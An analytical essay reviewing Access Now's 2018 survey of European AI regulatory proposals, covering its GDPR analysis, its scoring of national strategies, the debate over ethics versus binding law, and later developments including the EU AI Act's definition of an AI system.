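# Access Now's 2018 report "Mapping Regulatory Proposals for Artificial Intelligence in Europe"

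## The report and the European debate of 2018

Access Now's *Mapping Regulatory Proposals for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (November 2018) is a 51-page survey of European institutions' and governments' plans for artificial intelligence (AI) and how far those plans took human rights into account. It was published almost six years before the European Union (EU) had a law written specifically for AI. Its stated aim was to help everyone with a stake in AI, including trade unions, consumer groups, companies and legislators, take part in the technology's development.

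Access Now is an international non-profit organisation that defends human rights online, including privacy and free expression. It began in 2009 as a team of technologists who helped Iranians get back online during that year's election. It now runs a 24-hour security helpline for activists and journalists, gives grants, campaigns for policy changes and hosts the RightsCon conference.

Cori Crider, an independent researcher, did extensive work on the survey. The Vodafone Institute for Society and Communications, a think tank of the telecoms company Vodafone, supported it, but the credits do not give the sum. Telecoms companies have an interest in how Europe regulates data, and the survey's sharpest criticism is of internet platforms, which compete with them for some business. But Access Now also called for the swift adoption of the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on the confidentiality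 of communications that would have bound telecoms companies directly, so it is hard to read the survey as advocacy for its sponsor.

The report draws on strategy papers and analyses published by public bodies, and on consultations with experts in civil society, government and business. Readers can check most claims about the published strategies against the footnotes, but they cannot check the expert opinions, because Access Now neither named the experts nor said how many it consulted. When the report says that "most agreed" on some point, readers cannot tell how many people that was.

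### Investment plans and a data scandal

In April 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, set out its plans for AI in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. The paper was a "Communication", which announces policy without creating law. The Commission's main concern was money. Private investment in AI in 2016 was between €2.4 and €3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €12.1 to €18.6 billion in North America. The Commission wanted public and private investment to total at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, or about €7 billion a year, and then to exceed €20 billion a year over the following decade. Access Now mistakenly combined these targets as "20 billion Euros a year by 2020", which makes the first one nearly three times too large.

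The Commission promised less on rules. It would produce draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year, with advice from a panel of 52 experts, and guidance on product liability by mid-2019. Otherwise, it would monitor developments and review existing laws "if necessary". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Policy Brief* summed up the plan as concrete funding for research, clear social goals and "more thinking about everything else". That summary is slightly unfair, because the Commission also wrote that self-regulation could supply only a first set of benchmarks, and that public authorities had to keep the legal framework in line with fundamental rights (the EU's term for human rights in its own law).

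In 2018 the public had a new reason to distrust companies that collect data. In March the British newspaper *The Observer* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. In July the UK's data protection regulator announced that it intended to fine Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the old law. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which applied from 25 May 2018, raised the maximum to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is larger. Governments were trying to attract AI companies, which typically need vast quantities of data, while regulators were gaining the power to impose much larger fines for misusing data.

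### Binding law, soft law and the bodies behind them

Binding law, or hard law, consists of rules that courts or regulators can enforce, such as the GDPR. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and standards that nobody is legally required to follow, such as the ethics guidelines the Commission planned. This difference is central to much of the survey because Access Now found that most governments preferred ethics to enforceable rules.

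In October 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body of the independent public authorities that enforce data protection law in Europe, adopted its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*. The European Data Protection Board replaced the Working Party in May 2018. The guidelines are not law, but the same authorities decide whom to investigate under the GDPR, so a company that ignores their interpretation of it risks being investigated.

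Unlike the regulators, the EU can pass statutes, which take two main forms. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive requires each state to pass its own law. The EU also has a regulator for its own institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor. Giovanni Buttarelli held that office in 2018 and used it to press for stricter control of the large internet platforms.

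The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has many members outside it. It is the body behind the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the states that have joined it. However, its main contribution to the AI debate by 2018 was a non-binding expert study from March of that year.

### What existing law required of an employer

One of the survey's four invented cases shows how far the GDPR already reached. A 19-year-old student with a solid academic record applies for jobs in shops. He has to answer questions through a chatbot and a webcam, though he struggles with social anxiety and finds it uncomfortable to speak to a camera. Software analyses the interview, and he is rejected, often instantly and with no further detail. Large retailers were already using similar tools.

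Article 22 of the GDPR gives the student the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on him. Recital 71, in the preamble, gives recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example. (A recital helps lawyers interpret the Regulation but is not binding by itself, as the legal website ISW Legal explains in *GDPR Recitals*.) There are three exceptions, which the law firm CMS sets out in its account of recruitment: the employer may automate the decision if a law authorises it, a contract makes it necessary, or the applicant explicitly consents. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must still let the student challenge the result and have a person review it.

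The weak point is the word "solely", because it is unclear whether a person has made the decision when a manager only glances at each score before pressing "reject". The UK regulator's current guidance, ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, treats a decision as fully automated when no human has had a meaningful part in it. That covers managers who approve results without considering them, but leaves plenty of room to argue about what "meaningful" requires. Access Now recognised this difficulty, noting that most AI applications in use involve some human participation and that the software may still have steered the outcome.

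The employer also has to tell applicants that it is profiling them, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Access Now also listed an explanation of the individual decision as a legal requirement, but the law was less certain than that. The report's footnotes cite a 2017 article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi whose title states that the GDPR contains no such right, and other scholars who disagreed with them.

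An organisation must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It must examine the dangers and decide how to reduce them. The Working Party had published a list of warning signs, and the webcam interview shows several of them. It scores people, can determine whether they get work, may handle data on a large scale, and relies on new technology. Access Now concluded that most organisations wanting to use AI on people would have to carry out such an assessment first.

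### Stated purposes and unknown patterns

The rules so far are demanding, but an employer could follow them. The principle of purpose limitation is harder to follow. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes and may not later use it in a way incompatible with them.

A year later, the same retailer holds thousands of recorded interviews, which it collected to fill particular vacancies. A software company offers to search them, together with staff records, for anything that predicts which recruits will stay. Nobody knows beforehand what the search will find, though it might be a turn of phrase or the hour at which people apply. The retailer therefore could not have told applicants at the outset what it would look for, or why it needed each piece of data. The related duty to collect no more than necessary raises the same problem, since nobody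 can say what is necessary before the search is over.

The retailer probably could not rely on consent. According to the regulators' guidelines, consent counts only if people have a genuine choice, and someone who needs a job cannot easily refuse. Consent must also be specific, so a request to use the data for "future innovations" would fail.

A 2015 opinion by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which Access Now summarised, offers a partial solution. An organisation may keep research separate from decisions about individuals, so that data gathered for research do not later influence a consequential decision about someone without that person's knowledge or consent. The retailer might then be able to study its old interviews for general patterns, but it could not secretly use the findings to assess the next applicant. This only reduces the conflict, because the retailer wants the patterns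 in order to select people. An ethics group that advised the Supervisor saw "limits to the GDPR even prior to its application".

### Police use of data

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually known as the Police Directive, governs police use of personal data in place of the GDPR, which the EU adopted on the same day. It imposes many of the same duties as the GDPR, including impact assessments, and adds some suited to criminal investigations. Police must distinguish, as far as practicable, between suspects, convicted people, victims and witnesses, and they must separate data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. Every member state must also have an independent authority with effective powers over police data, such as the power to ban a particular use.

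Access Now doubted that these distinctions would hold when AI was used. A facial recognition camera scans everyone in a crowd, most of whom are neither suspects nor witnesses. Predictive policing software may learn from arrest records. An arrest is a fact, but the record also reflects an officer's judgement that somebody was worth detaining, and it does not show whether a court later convicted them.

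The survey omits an important provision, Article 11 of the Directive. This is the police counterpart of Article 22 and requires states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. It has a large exception, because EU or national law can authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards. The Directive in general leaves much to national legislatures. The *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argued that expanding surveillance powers put the adequacy of EU data protection law in question.

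### What the survey covered and what it left out

Access Now examined the Commission, the data protection authorities and the Council of Europe at European level. It then covered France, Germany, the United Kingdom (still an EU member at the time), a joint declaration by the Nordic and Baltic governments, Finland, Denmark, Italy and Spain. Counting the declaration's signatories, the report includes 11 of the 28 member states and omits Poland and the Netherlands, for example. Some countries had little to examine yet. Germany had published only the "cornerstones" of a strategy, and Spain's expert group had not reported.

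Access Now chose documents that dealt explicitly with AI or with the mass use of data. It left out each country's general civil law, as well as forthcoming legislation on matters such as cybersecurity and the free flow of data, and it did not fully cover product liability, patient confidentiality or employment law. These limits were a sensible way to keep the task manageable, but they mean the survey will understate the protection a worker can claim in court in a country with strong equality law and a thin AI strategy.

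AlgorithmWatch made a similar objection on 19 November 2018 in *AccessNow maps regulatory proposals for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*. The organisation, which studies automated decision-making, welcomed the survey but thought "AI" was the wrong category. That category includes software that predicts when a machine will need repair, which threatens nobody's rights, but by most accounts excludes COMPAS, an American program that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend and can affect their liberty. AlgorithmWatch wanted regulators to look at any system that makes or supports decisions about people, whatever technique it uses.

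Access Now had partly addressed this criticism. It included older papers on "big data" that hardly used the term AI, and it reported its experts' view that nobody could judge the need to "regulate AI" in the abstract. But its choice of documents still followed the governments' own vocabulary, so the criticism holds on that point. AlgorithmWatch gave the example of EU employment equality law, which might protect platform workers from discrimination by the software that manages them.

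### The Toronto Declaration and the companion report

The survey was Access Now's third substantial text on AI that year. In May 2018, around the RightsCon conference in Toronto, Access Now and partner organisations had drafted and published the Toronto Declaration. The Declaration concerns equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software derives its rules from data. It is a civil society statement with no legal force, but it appeals to human rights law, which binds states. The survey's standard on discrimination draws on the Declaration and requires public and private bodies to try to prevent discriminatory results and to provide an effective remedy when they occur.

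The companion report, *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also appeared in November 2018, with Lindsey Andersen as lead author. It starts with the technology and works through the rights that it could affect, and it is not limited to Europe. It explains, for instance, how a program that never sees a person's race can still produce racially biased results if it uses income or postal code. Its recommendations fall into four groups: data protection rules, safeguards for government use, safeguards for private use, and more research.

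Data protection comes first on Andersen's list. The European survey also relies heavily on it, but warns that it "is not a panacea". For example, a police force might buy a map that marks neighbourhoods as dangerous based on aggregate arrest figures. If the map contains no personal data, neither the GDPR nor the Police Directive applies to it, even if the arrests were biased.

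## How the survey scored the strategies

The papers Access Now collected had different purposes: some governments wanted to attract investors, while regulators were explaining the law. To compare them, Access Now drew up ten criteria and marked each paper from 1 to 3. It took some criteria from the rights and principles named in the strategies, and others from the most widely acknowledged problems with AI, citing a 2018 study by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. It needed the second source because criteria taken only from the strategies would have missed anything that all of them left out.

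| Criterion | What Access Now asked for |
|---|---|
| Transparency | People learn when AI has played a part in a decision about them, and receive a clear explanation |
| Accountability | Those who build or use a system answer for it, and anyone it harms has a remedy |
| Privacy | The demand for training data does not override people's privacy |
| Freedom of conscience and expression | Neither states nor companies use AI to limit opinion or speech |
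| Equality and non-discrimination | Every system undergoes a rigorous audit for bias |
| Due process | AI never undermines a fair trial, particularly in criminal justice, immigration and national security |
| Data protection and user control | People control their data and need not give it up to use internet services |
| Collective rights | A free press and free elections receive protection beyond data protection law |
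| Economic rights and work | AI's economic gains do not come at the expense of the poorest |
| Laws of war | No standard given |

Some of the criteria are strict. For important decisions, Access Now generally wanted public bodies to choose a more explainable system over a more accurate one. Under the equality criterion, software that sorts people by a proxy for race, such as postcode, should get the same scrutiny as software that sorts them by race itself. The last criterion, on autonomous weapons, is hardly a criterion, because Access Now wrote that the subject was beyond the paper's scope and noted only that major member states had not ruled these weapons out.

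### Twelve rows and three marks

The chart in the annex has twelve rows, although there were ten criteria, and Access Now did not explain the difference. One added row is for the right to a human decision-maker, which resembles Article 22 of the GDPR. The other comes from splitting the criterion on collective rights into one row for elections and another for "collective data rights". That criterion also covered the free press, which has no row.

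A mark of 1 means the paper does not account for the right. A 2 means it mentions the right but offers no settled proposal, or only soft law. A 3 means it contains "a concrete or hard law proposal".

The definition of a 3 combines concreteness and legal force, but a proposal can be concrete without being law. The European Commission's strategy received a 3 for economic rights, where it mainly offered retraining schemes and EU funding. The UK Information Commissioner's Office received a 3 for elections, where it called for an "ethical pause" in targeted political advertising. Neither is an enforceable rule, so the number of 3s is not the number of binding proposals.

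### The results

Access Now published the individual marks without totals. The averages below are a separate calculation based on its chart. Each is the sum of a paper's marks divided by the number of marks it received.

| Paper or body | Type | Average (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Villani report, France | Adviser | 2.29 |
| EU data protection authorities | Regulator | 2.17 |
| ICO, UK | Regulator | 2.13 |
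| House of Lords report, UK | Adviser | 2.00 |
| Germany (July 2018 outline) | Government | 1.92 |
| EU strategy | Government | 1.83 |
| Council of Europe study | Adviser | 1.83 |
| UK strategy | Government | 1.67 |
| French strategy (eleven rows) | Government | 1.64 |
| Italy | Government | 1.58 |
| Finland | Government | 1.33 |
| Nordic-Baltic declaration | Government | 1.33 |
| Denmark | Government | 1.00 |

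The Villani report and the ICO each have one cell marked "2/3", which counts here as 2.5. Spain has no marks because its expert group had not yet reported. The averages treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which the scale does not establish, so a difference of about a tenth means very little.

The French and UK governments planned weaker measures than their advisers recommended. In France, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani led an advisory mission whose report proposed discrimination impact assessments, public funding for groups that investigate AI, and collective legal actions over data. The government's strategy drew on that report but mostly kept the softer parts, such as an international panel of experts and research into explainable models. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office made detailed recommendations on audits and privacy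 notices, but the government had no plans to require businesses to tell the public how and when they use AI to make decisions about people.

This comparison is a little unfair to governments. An adviser does not have to get a proposal through parliament or pay for it, and a data protection regulator can score a 3 more easily because its work is about binding law. The Council of Europe's study shows the opposite effect. Access Now praised it for covering most of the major human rights, but it scored no higher than the Commission's strategy because the study's experts preferred transparency, ethical frameworks and risk assessments to "direct regulation" at that stage.

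Denmark received a 1 in every row. Its AI policy was part of a plan for "digital growth", and its main regulatory proposals were to open up government data and loosen rules. The scores cover only what the government wrote about AI, and the GDPR protected people in Denmark as it did in Germany.

### Rights covered and rights neglected

Privacy has the highest average score across the eight government papers, at 2.13, followed by transparency, data protection and economic rights at 1.88 each. Every national strategy except Denmark's called for transparent AI, but most relied on research to make systems explainable. Access Now argued that governments could act without waiting for new techniques, by requiring organisations to disclose a system's purpose and the source of its training data, and by having auditors compare its inputs with its outputs.

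Most national strategies set aside money to retrain people who lose their jobs to automation, but Access Now found that none of them approached work through labour rights. Governments also tended to discuss accountability narrowly, as product liability, such as who pays when a driverless car injures someone. Product liability does not help a woman whom a recruitment program has unfairly rejected; she may need discrimination law or a regulator.

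Access Now called due process "a consistent gap", but its online summary, *Mapping artificial intelligence strategies in Europe*, seems to contradict this by listing discrimination in criminal justice among the most widely reported issues. This is probably because the British, French and Italian papers discussed COMPAS, the American program for predicting reoffending, as a well-known case of bias but said much less about police in their own countries. Yet the French city of Nice had hired the defence contractor Thales to develop predictive policing tools, Kent Police had used predictive software since 2013, and Durham Constabulary had a program for bail decisions that took account of a suspect's postcode.

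In one of the survey's invented cases, campaigners in London organise a protest against a visiting head of state. Facial recognition identifies them as they arrive, other software picks out likely protesters from their contacts, and police arrest several dozen people, some with no previous convictions. The police release them without charge six to twelve hours later, after the protest. A strategy that promises explainable AI and retraining does not address such arrests, which could happen even if the software worked exactly as intended.

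Free expression averages 1.25 among the eight government papers, and only Germany's scored above 1. The survey's conclusions don't explain this score, because the paragraph headed "Freedom of Conscience and Expression" is about bias and discrimination, apparently through an editing mistake. Elections scored even lower, with all eight papers receiving a 1 in the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

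The strategies neglected collective harms almost as much. Access Now gave the example of navigation apps, which had sent so many commuters through one New Jersey town that it closed local roads to non-residents. This could harm residents without breaching anyone's data rights, and a complaint from one resident would have achieved little. Only the Villani report received a 3 for collective data rights. That score is hard to interpret, because Access Now wrote that the collective actions Villani proposed would exclude monetary penalties and then praised them for offering compensation.

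Access Now also found that none of the papers considered which uses of AI the law should ban. This is slightly too sweeping, since Access Now itself says the Villani report wanted boundaries for predictive algorithms in law enforcement, though these are less strict than a ban.

### A top mark for a law that restricts speech

Germany has the only 3 for free expression in the chart, evidently because of the NetzDG, a German law that threatens internet platforms with heavy fines over hate speech. Access Now considered criticism of the law "justified", and its introduction cited the law as possibly passed with too little thought for the consequences. It worried that platforms facing such fines would use software to remove posts, including lawful ones.

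By Access Now's own criterion, the law should have counted against Germany. It earned the top mark, 3, because the scale rates whether a concrete or binding measure exists on a subject and doesn't record whether that measure harms the right in question. A government could therefore, in principle, score 3 on every row with bad laws.

Access Now was marking the German Federal Government's *Eckpunkte der Bundesregierung für eine Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), a 12-page outline that mentions neither the hate speech law nor free expression. Germany therefore received credit for a statute outside its AI paper, while Denmark received none for the GDPR. If Access Now had counted only the outline, Germany's mark in this cell would have been 1, and its average would have fallen from 1.92 to 1.75, below that of the EU strategy.

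### An outline in place of a strategy

The outline dates from 18 July 2018. According to de.digital's *Federal Government adopts Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), the government adopted its full strategy that November after considering 109 comments and holding six specialist forums. The survey came out the same month, and Access Now made clear that it had only the outline. It also wrote that the strategy's publication had "reportedly been delayed" until November, but the outline had promised a strategy by the end of that month from the start.

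The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) addressed several of the survey's complaints. The government promised a round table with data protection authorities, whose expertise Access Now thought governments were neglecting. It also promised to protect the role of works councils, which represent employees, when companies introduce AI, whereas the outline had promised only to examine that role. The government would consider creating or expanding bodies to audit algorithmic decisions, and companies might have to show these bodies the whole process without revealing trade secrets.

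Most of this would still earn a 2, because the government was going to "review", "assess" or "examine", but the scores in two rows could change. The strategy's goal on media freedom might justify a 2 for free expression, which would bring Germany level with the EU at 1.83. The strategy also described the GDPR's right to have a person review a fully automated decision. The Commission seems to have received its 3 in that row for little more than noting the GDPR's limits on such decisions, and the same mark would return Germany to 1.92. Whether Germany or the EU ranks higher therefore depends on judgements on which reasonable readers could differ.

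### Unexplained marks and equal weights

Access Now did not publish a scoring procedure, so readers do not know who assigned the scores, whether a second person checked them, or which passage justified each one. For example, the House of Lords report received a 3 for the laws of war, but Access Now's account of that report does not mention weapons.

A score of 2 also covers a wide range of treatment. The Council of Europe's experts discussed the right to a fair trial at length and received a 2 for due process. Germany received the same score, though the closest its outline comes to the subject is a sentence promising that citizens would be able to understand administrative decisions and so have effective legal protection.

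An average gives every row equal weight, which is hard to defend when one row covers privacy and another covers autonomous weapons, a subject a data protection authority has no reason to address. The rows also overlap. Privacy, data protection and the right to a human decision-maker all draw on the GDPR, so a paper that discusses the GDPR well can gain marks in all three rows. Merging those rows into one lowers the EU data protection authorities' average from 2.17 to 2.00 and leaves the government papers in the same order, except that Finland moves slightly ahead of the Nordic-Baltic declaration. The weighting therefore affects the results less than the doubtful marks do.

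### Artificial intelligence or automated decisions

AlgorithmWatch objected to "AI" as a category, and a better scale would not have answered that objection. The term covers driverless cars, high-frequency trading, medical diagnosis and citizen scoring, which have little in common as regulatory problems.

Access Now and AlgorithmWatch had similar views on method. Access Now concluded that "every socially significant use of artificial intelligence should be assessed in context". AlgorithmWatch saw "great value" in the survey's human rights assessment and agreed that the work had to proceed sector by sector. The choice of category matters much more in a statute than in a survey, because none of the statute's duties apply to a system outside its definition.

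The EU chose "AI system" as the category for its AI Act, a binding law that entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains that the Act covers only systems that meet the definition in Article 3(1). The central requirement is that the system "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Scoop's *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights* reported that Access Now and over 110 other organisations had asked lawmakers to keep the definition broad.

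That settled which word the law would use, but not how broadly it applies. Before the guidelines appeared, AlgorithmWatch and its partners asked the Commission to confirm that comparatively simple systems were covered. According to EDRi's *European Commission guidelines on the AI Act implementation must center human rights*, 27 organisations and experts backed the request.

The Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI systems exclude software that only follows rules written by people, as well as some uses of linear and logistic regression to improve mathematical optimisation, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of an outcome, such as a defendant reoffending. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide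 clarity* (2025) that logistic regression does fall within the definition.

A risk score like COMPAS is not obviously a tool for optimisation, so the exclusion may not apply to it. But if people had written all of its scoring rules by hand, the Act would not cover it, however much a judge relied on the score.

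## The argument that ethics cannot replace law

Most of the governments that Access Now scored relied on ethics to keep AI within limits, which the organisation thought was a mistake. The French government promised an "ethical framework", the UK was setting up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and Finland, in its paper on the future of work, treated ethics as the main restraint on AI.

Access Now argued that ethical principles could set higher standards for companies than the law does, but could not replace the law. In 2018, software could already influence whether a bank offered someone a loan, whether an employer saw their CV and whether the police granted them bail. If a company broke its own voluntary principles, the people it harmed could not enforce them in court. Human rights law already set standards that courts applied, so Europe did not need to invent new ones. Access Now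 complained that the Finnish government called for "some type of vision" of a good AI society without mentioning the rights that had guided Europe for decades.

Access Now urged authorities to be "vigilant that ethics does not become a smokescreen for an unregulated technical environment". Critics now call this ethics washing, which means talking about ethics to fend off regulation or to make a harmful product look respectable. The Council of Europe's experts suspected "some actors" of this too, but accepted that others might simply need time to think about competing values.

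The experts Access Now consulted disagreed about ethics. Some welcomed companies' interest in it as an unusual attempt to get things right early. Others thought the word so vague that people with very different views could all endorse it. A third group pointed to medicine, where ethics boards review significant research projects. That example partly supports Access Now's argument, because medical researchers often cannot legally begin a trial without a board's approval.

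The weakest step in the argument is the claim that human rights are already defined and enforceable. Human rights treaties bind states, but companies build much of the AI in question. Lane (2022), in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, found that human rights law on AI was "far from being fully evolved", particularly on what private businesses must do and how anyone can hold them to account. A rejected job applicant would normally rely on the GDPR or equality law, which turn rights into duties for employers. Where no such law exists, the applicant has little to enforce until legislators write one.

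### A cautious case for law

Access Now was still wary of new statutes. It warned against "knee-jerk lawmaking", and its experts cited the EU's debate on the Copyright Directive and the German hate speech law as possible examples. It saw no need for "iron-clad regulation across the board". It allowed that existing human rights and data protection law might be enough if public bodies had the money and the will to enforce it, so a reader could accept its whole argument against relying on ethics without wanting an AI Act.

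Governments gave several reasons for waiting, and cited investment most often. Finland wanted to base its rules on data on the needs of business and "not on data protection first". The Commission supported "sandboxes", in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, even in transport and healthcare.

Access Now answered with the history of car safety. In 1965 the American campaigner Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on carmakers that refused to introduce basic safety measures. Carmakers then began to compete on safety, and European manufacturers benefited. One former executive recalled that under regulation "nobody has to worry about being at a competitive disadvantage".

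This shows that an industry can prosper under safety rules, but not that the rules made it prosper or that they cost nothing. Access Now's own footnote dates the three-point seat belt to 1959, six years before Nader's book. People who buy a safer car protect themselves, whereas employers buy recruitment software, and an applicant it wrongly rejects cannot respond by refusing to buy it. Respect for rights may therefore sell less well than seat belts did, which is a reason to make it compulsory. EU rules can bind foreign companies that sell in Europe, so those companies gain no advantage there by ignoring them, but the rules cannot stop investors from funding laboratories elsewhere.

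The second reason was uncertainty about a new technology. Legislators feared that a hasty law would soon be out of date, and when the House of Lords committee asked witnesses about regulation, few could suggest specific rules. Access Now replied that organisations were already using AI in employment, schools, parole and credit, and asked whether it could "truly be too soon to consider hard legal constraints". It also cited Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who said that technology companies had gone largely unregulated for two decades and had left "a lot of broken things" to mend.

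This reply works for uses that already exist. A legislator doesn't have to predict the future of AI to decide what a bank must tell someone it refuses a loan. The reply is weaker as a case for one general statute, which would also have to cover uses nobody has thought of yet, and there the Lords' witnesses had a reasonable objection.

Some governments hoped that research would make regulation unnecessary, above all by making AI systems explainable. Access Now saw "some merit" in this hope, but the disclosure and audits it recommended did not have to wait for the research. This reply succeeds, but Access Now could have gone further. Even if researchers solved the problem and a woman could learn exactly how a program marked her down for a career break, she would still need a law that makes this wrong and somebody with the power to correct it.

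Finally, governments could argue that existing law had hardly begun to work. The GDPR was six months old, and data protection authorities preferred to give advice before imposing fines. Access Now largely agreed, adding that the authorities needed more resources and that data protection could not cover every harm. But the GDPR's newness is a reason to postpone new law, not to replace law with ethics, because the GDPR is itself binding.

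### Questions that law leaves open

The defenders of ethics had better reasons than wanting to avoid regulation. In his report, Villani accepted that legislation must control AI but observed that technology moves faster than parliaments. Until the law catches up, engineers have to decide what to build. Villani wanted their training to include ethics so that they could recognise moral problems, and he thought this might protect people better than a habit of doing the legal minimum.

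Buttarelli had set up a group of outside advisers because regulators faced questions that "legal analysis alone cannot address". The EDPS Ethics Advisory Group's *Towards a digital ethics* (2018) denied that ethics should fill gaps in data protection law with looser rules. The group worried instead that data protection law had become so technical that companies and regulators could lose sight of its purpose. A retailer might complete every required assessment of its interview software without asking whether it should judge a nervous teenager by his face. The group refused to draw up an ethical checklist because people who had ticked every box would feel free to stop thinking.

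The philosopher Luciano Floridi, one of the group's authors, distinguished two kinds of ethics in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018). "Hard ethics" comes before legislation and helps to shape it, while "soft ethics" concerns what else an organisation should do once it has complied with the law. Soft ethics therefore depends on having decent laws to comply with, and makes little sense under a government that disregards human rights.

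Access Now's position is close to Floridi's. Its statement that the value of ethics "comes on top of legal obligations" describes soft ethics. It also practised hard ethics without using the term, because its view that public bodies should generally prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one is a moral judgement about what the law should require.

The philosopher Cansu Canca argued against the idea that human rights could replace ethics altogether, which is a bolder claim than Access Now's. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, called this a shortcut that leaves the problem unsolved. As Stephen Downes summarised her reasoning, an act can be wrong without violating a human right. For example, nobody has a human right to be told the truth, but lying to someone can still be wrong.

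A list of rights also doesn't establish which one should take priority when two of them conflict. In another of Access Now's invented cases, a state health service gives an AI company years of eye scans to improve the diagnosis of a disease that causes blindness. The service removes names and addresses, but some patients later turn out to be identifiable. The case loosely follows a real one, in which the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, the data of 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. The UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken data protection law in how it handed over the data. That finding left open how much privacy patients should give up for earlier diagnosis, and what the health service should receive in return for such valuable data.

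Human rights lawyers reply that courts settle such conflicts all the time. OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize "ethics" over human rights?* sets out the usual test, under which a restriction on a right must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* adds that ethicists have struggled to define fairness partly because they overlook how judges apply it case by case.

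A judge who weighs privacy against earlier diagnosis is still making a moral judgement, so the test does not make ethics redundant. But the judge has to give reasons, the losing side can often appeal, and the result is binding, none of which is required of a company's ethics board. Chatham House, a British think tank, concluded that neither ethics nor human rights can substitute for the other, which seems right, but only those on Access Now's side explain who can make an unwilling company comply.

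### Harms that no individual can contest

Another objection is that human rights mostly belong to individuals, while AI often affects whole groups. Villani argued that a law built around the individual doesn't suit systems that look for hidden trends in huge amounts of data, and called for collective rights over data. Access Now praised this idea and conceded that one person exercising her rights "will not always be best placed" to challenge a mass system.

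The navigation apps that clogged a New Jersey town with traffic caused similar trouble in Maryland, where frustrated residents of one city reported fake car crashes so the apps would route drivers elsewhere.

The objection is sound, but it applies more to individual rights than to law. Many ordinary laws, such as speed limits and competition rules, already protect groups. In Oakland, California, which Access Now held up as an example, an ordinance requires police to bring any proposed surveillance technology before a city privacy commission. Residents do not have to prove that the technology has harmed them personally. Voluntary ethics has no advantage here, because neither a neighbourhood nor an individual can enforce a company's principles.

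### The Expert Group's guidelines

The ethics guidelines that the Commission had promised in 2018 appeared on 8 April 2019 as voluntary guidance. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group based them on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group turned these into seven requirements and a list of questions that organisations could use to assess their own systems.

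Fanny Hidvégi, Access Now's European policy manager, was a member of the group and co-wrote her organisation's response, *Laying down the law on AI*, with her colleague Daniel Leufer. They called the process "misguided from the start" because the Commission had given business representatives a majority and civil society only a handful of seats. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights* similarly complained that suggestions for ethics guidelines in general often came from technology companies, while citizens had little say.

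Access Now liked that the group that wrote the guidelines had derived its principles from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, because legislators could later turn them into law more easily. Its main criticism was that the group had defined trustworthy AI as "lawful, ethical and robust" but left out the lawful part. The group told developers to obey the law without explaining what the law required, and assumed that ethics would cover the gaps. Access Now also thought the group had ignored the advertising business model, which Access Now believed made abuses of social media profitable.

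Access Now disagreed with the Supervisor's advisers about checklists. The expert group had presented its questions as a prompt for reflection, not as boxes to tick. Hidvégi and Leufer answered that such reflection has its place "only after we have ticked all the boxes" for law and human rights. A person harmed by a system has good reason to prefer the boxes, because it is much easier to show that a company left one unticked than to show that it did not reflect enough.

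The guidelines' treatment of fairness supports Access Now's argument. The group acknowledged that people interpret the word in many different ways, and as OpenGlobalRights pointed out, an appeal to fairness cannot by itself establish when a company has done too little about a biased algorithm. But the guidelines left out law partly because the Commission had asked the group for separate policy recommendations, which the group published that June. The OpenGlobalRights article also reports that the group never meant its guidelines to replace regulation. The guidelines did not stop the Commission from preparing legislation, which it was doing by 2020, so they do not seem to have worked as a way to avoid regulation. They were, however, weak protection for anyone harmed in the meantime.

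### The roundtables of 2020

On 7 December 2020 Access Now, again with the Vodafone Institute, published *Europe's approach to artificial intelligence*, a follow-up to its survey. This time it held roundtables and interviews with officials, companies, campaigners and academics under the Chatham House rule, which lets others repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. People may speak more frankly under this rule, but readers cannot check whether a given view came from a minister's adviser or a lobbyist.

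The participants agreed most about transparency, and most supported public registers of the AI systems that governments use, but some doubted that transparency would produce trust. Access Now's press text, *For a truly "Trustworthy AI," EU must protect rights and deliver benefits* (2020), omits that doubt and calls a mandatory register "a must" in its summary of what stakeholders agreed on.

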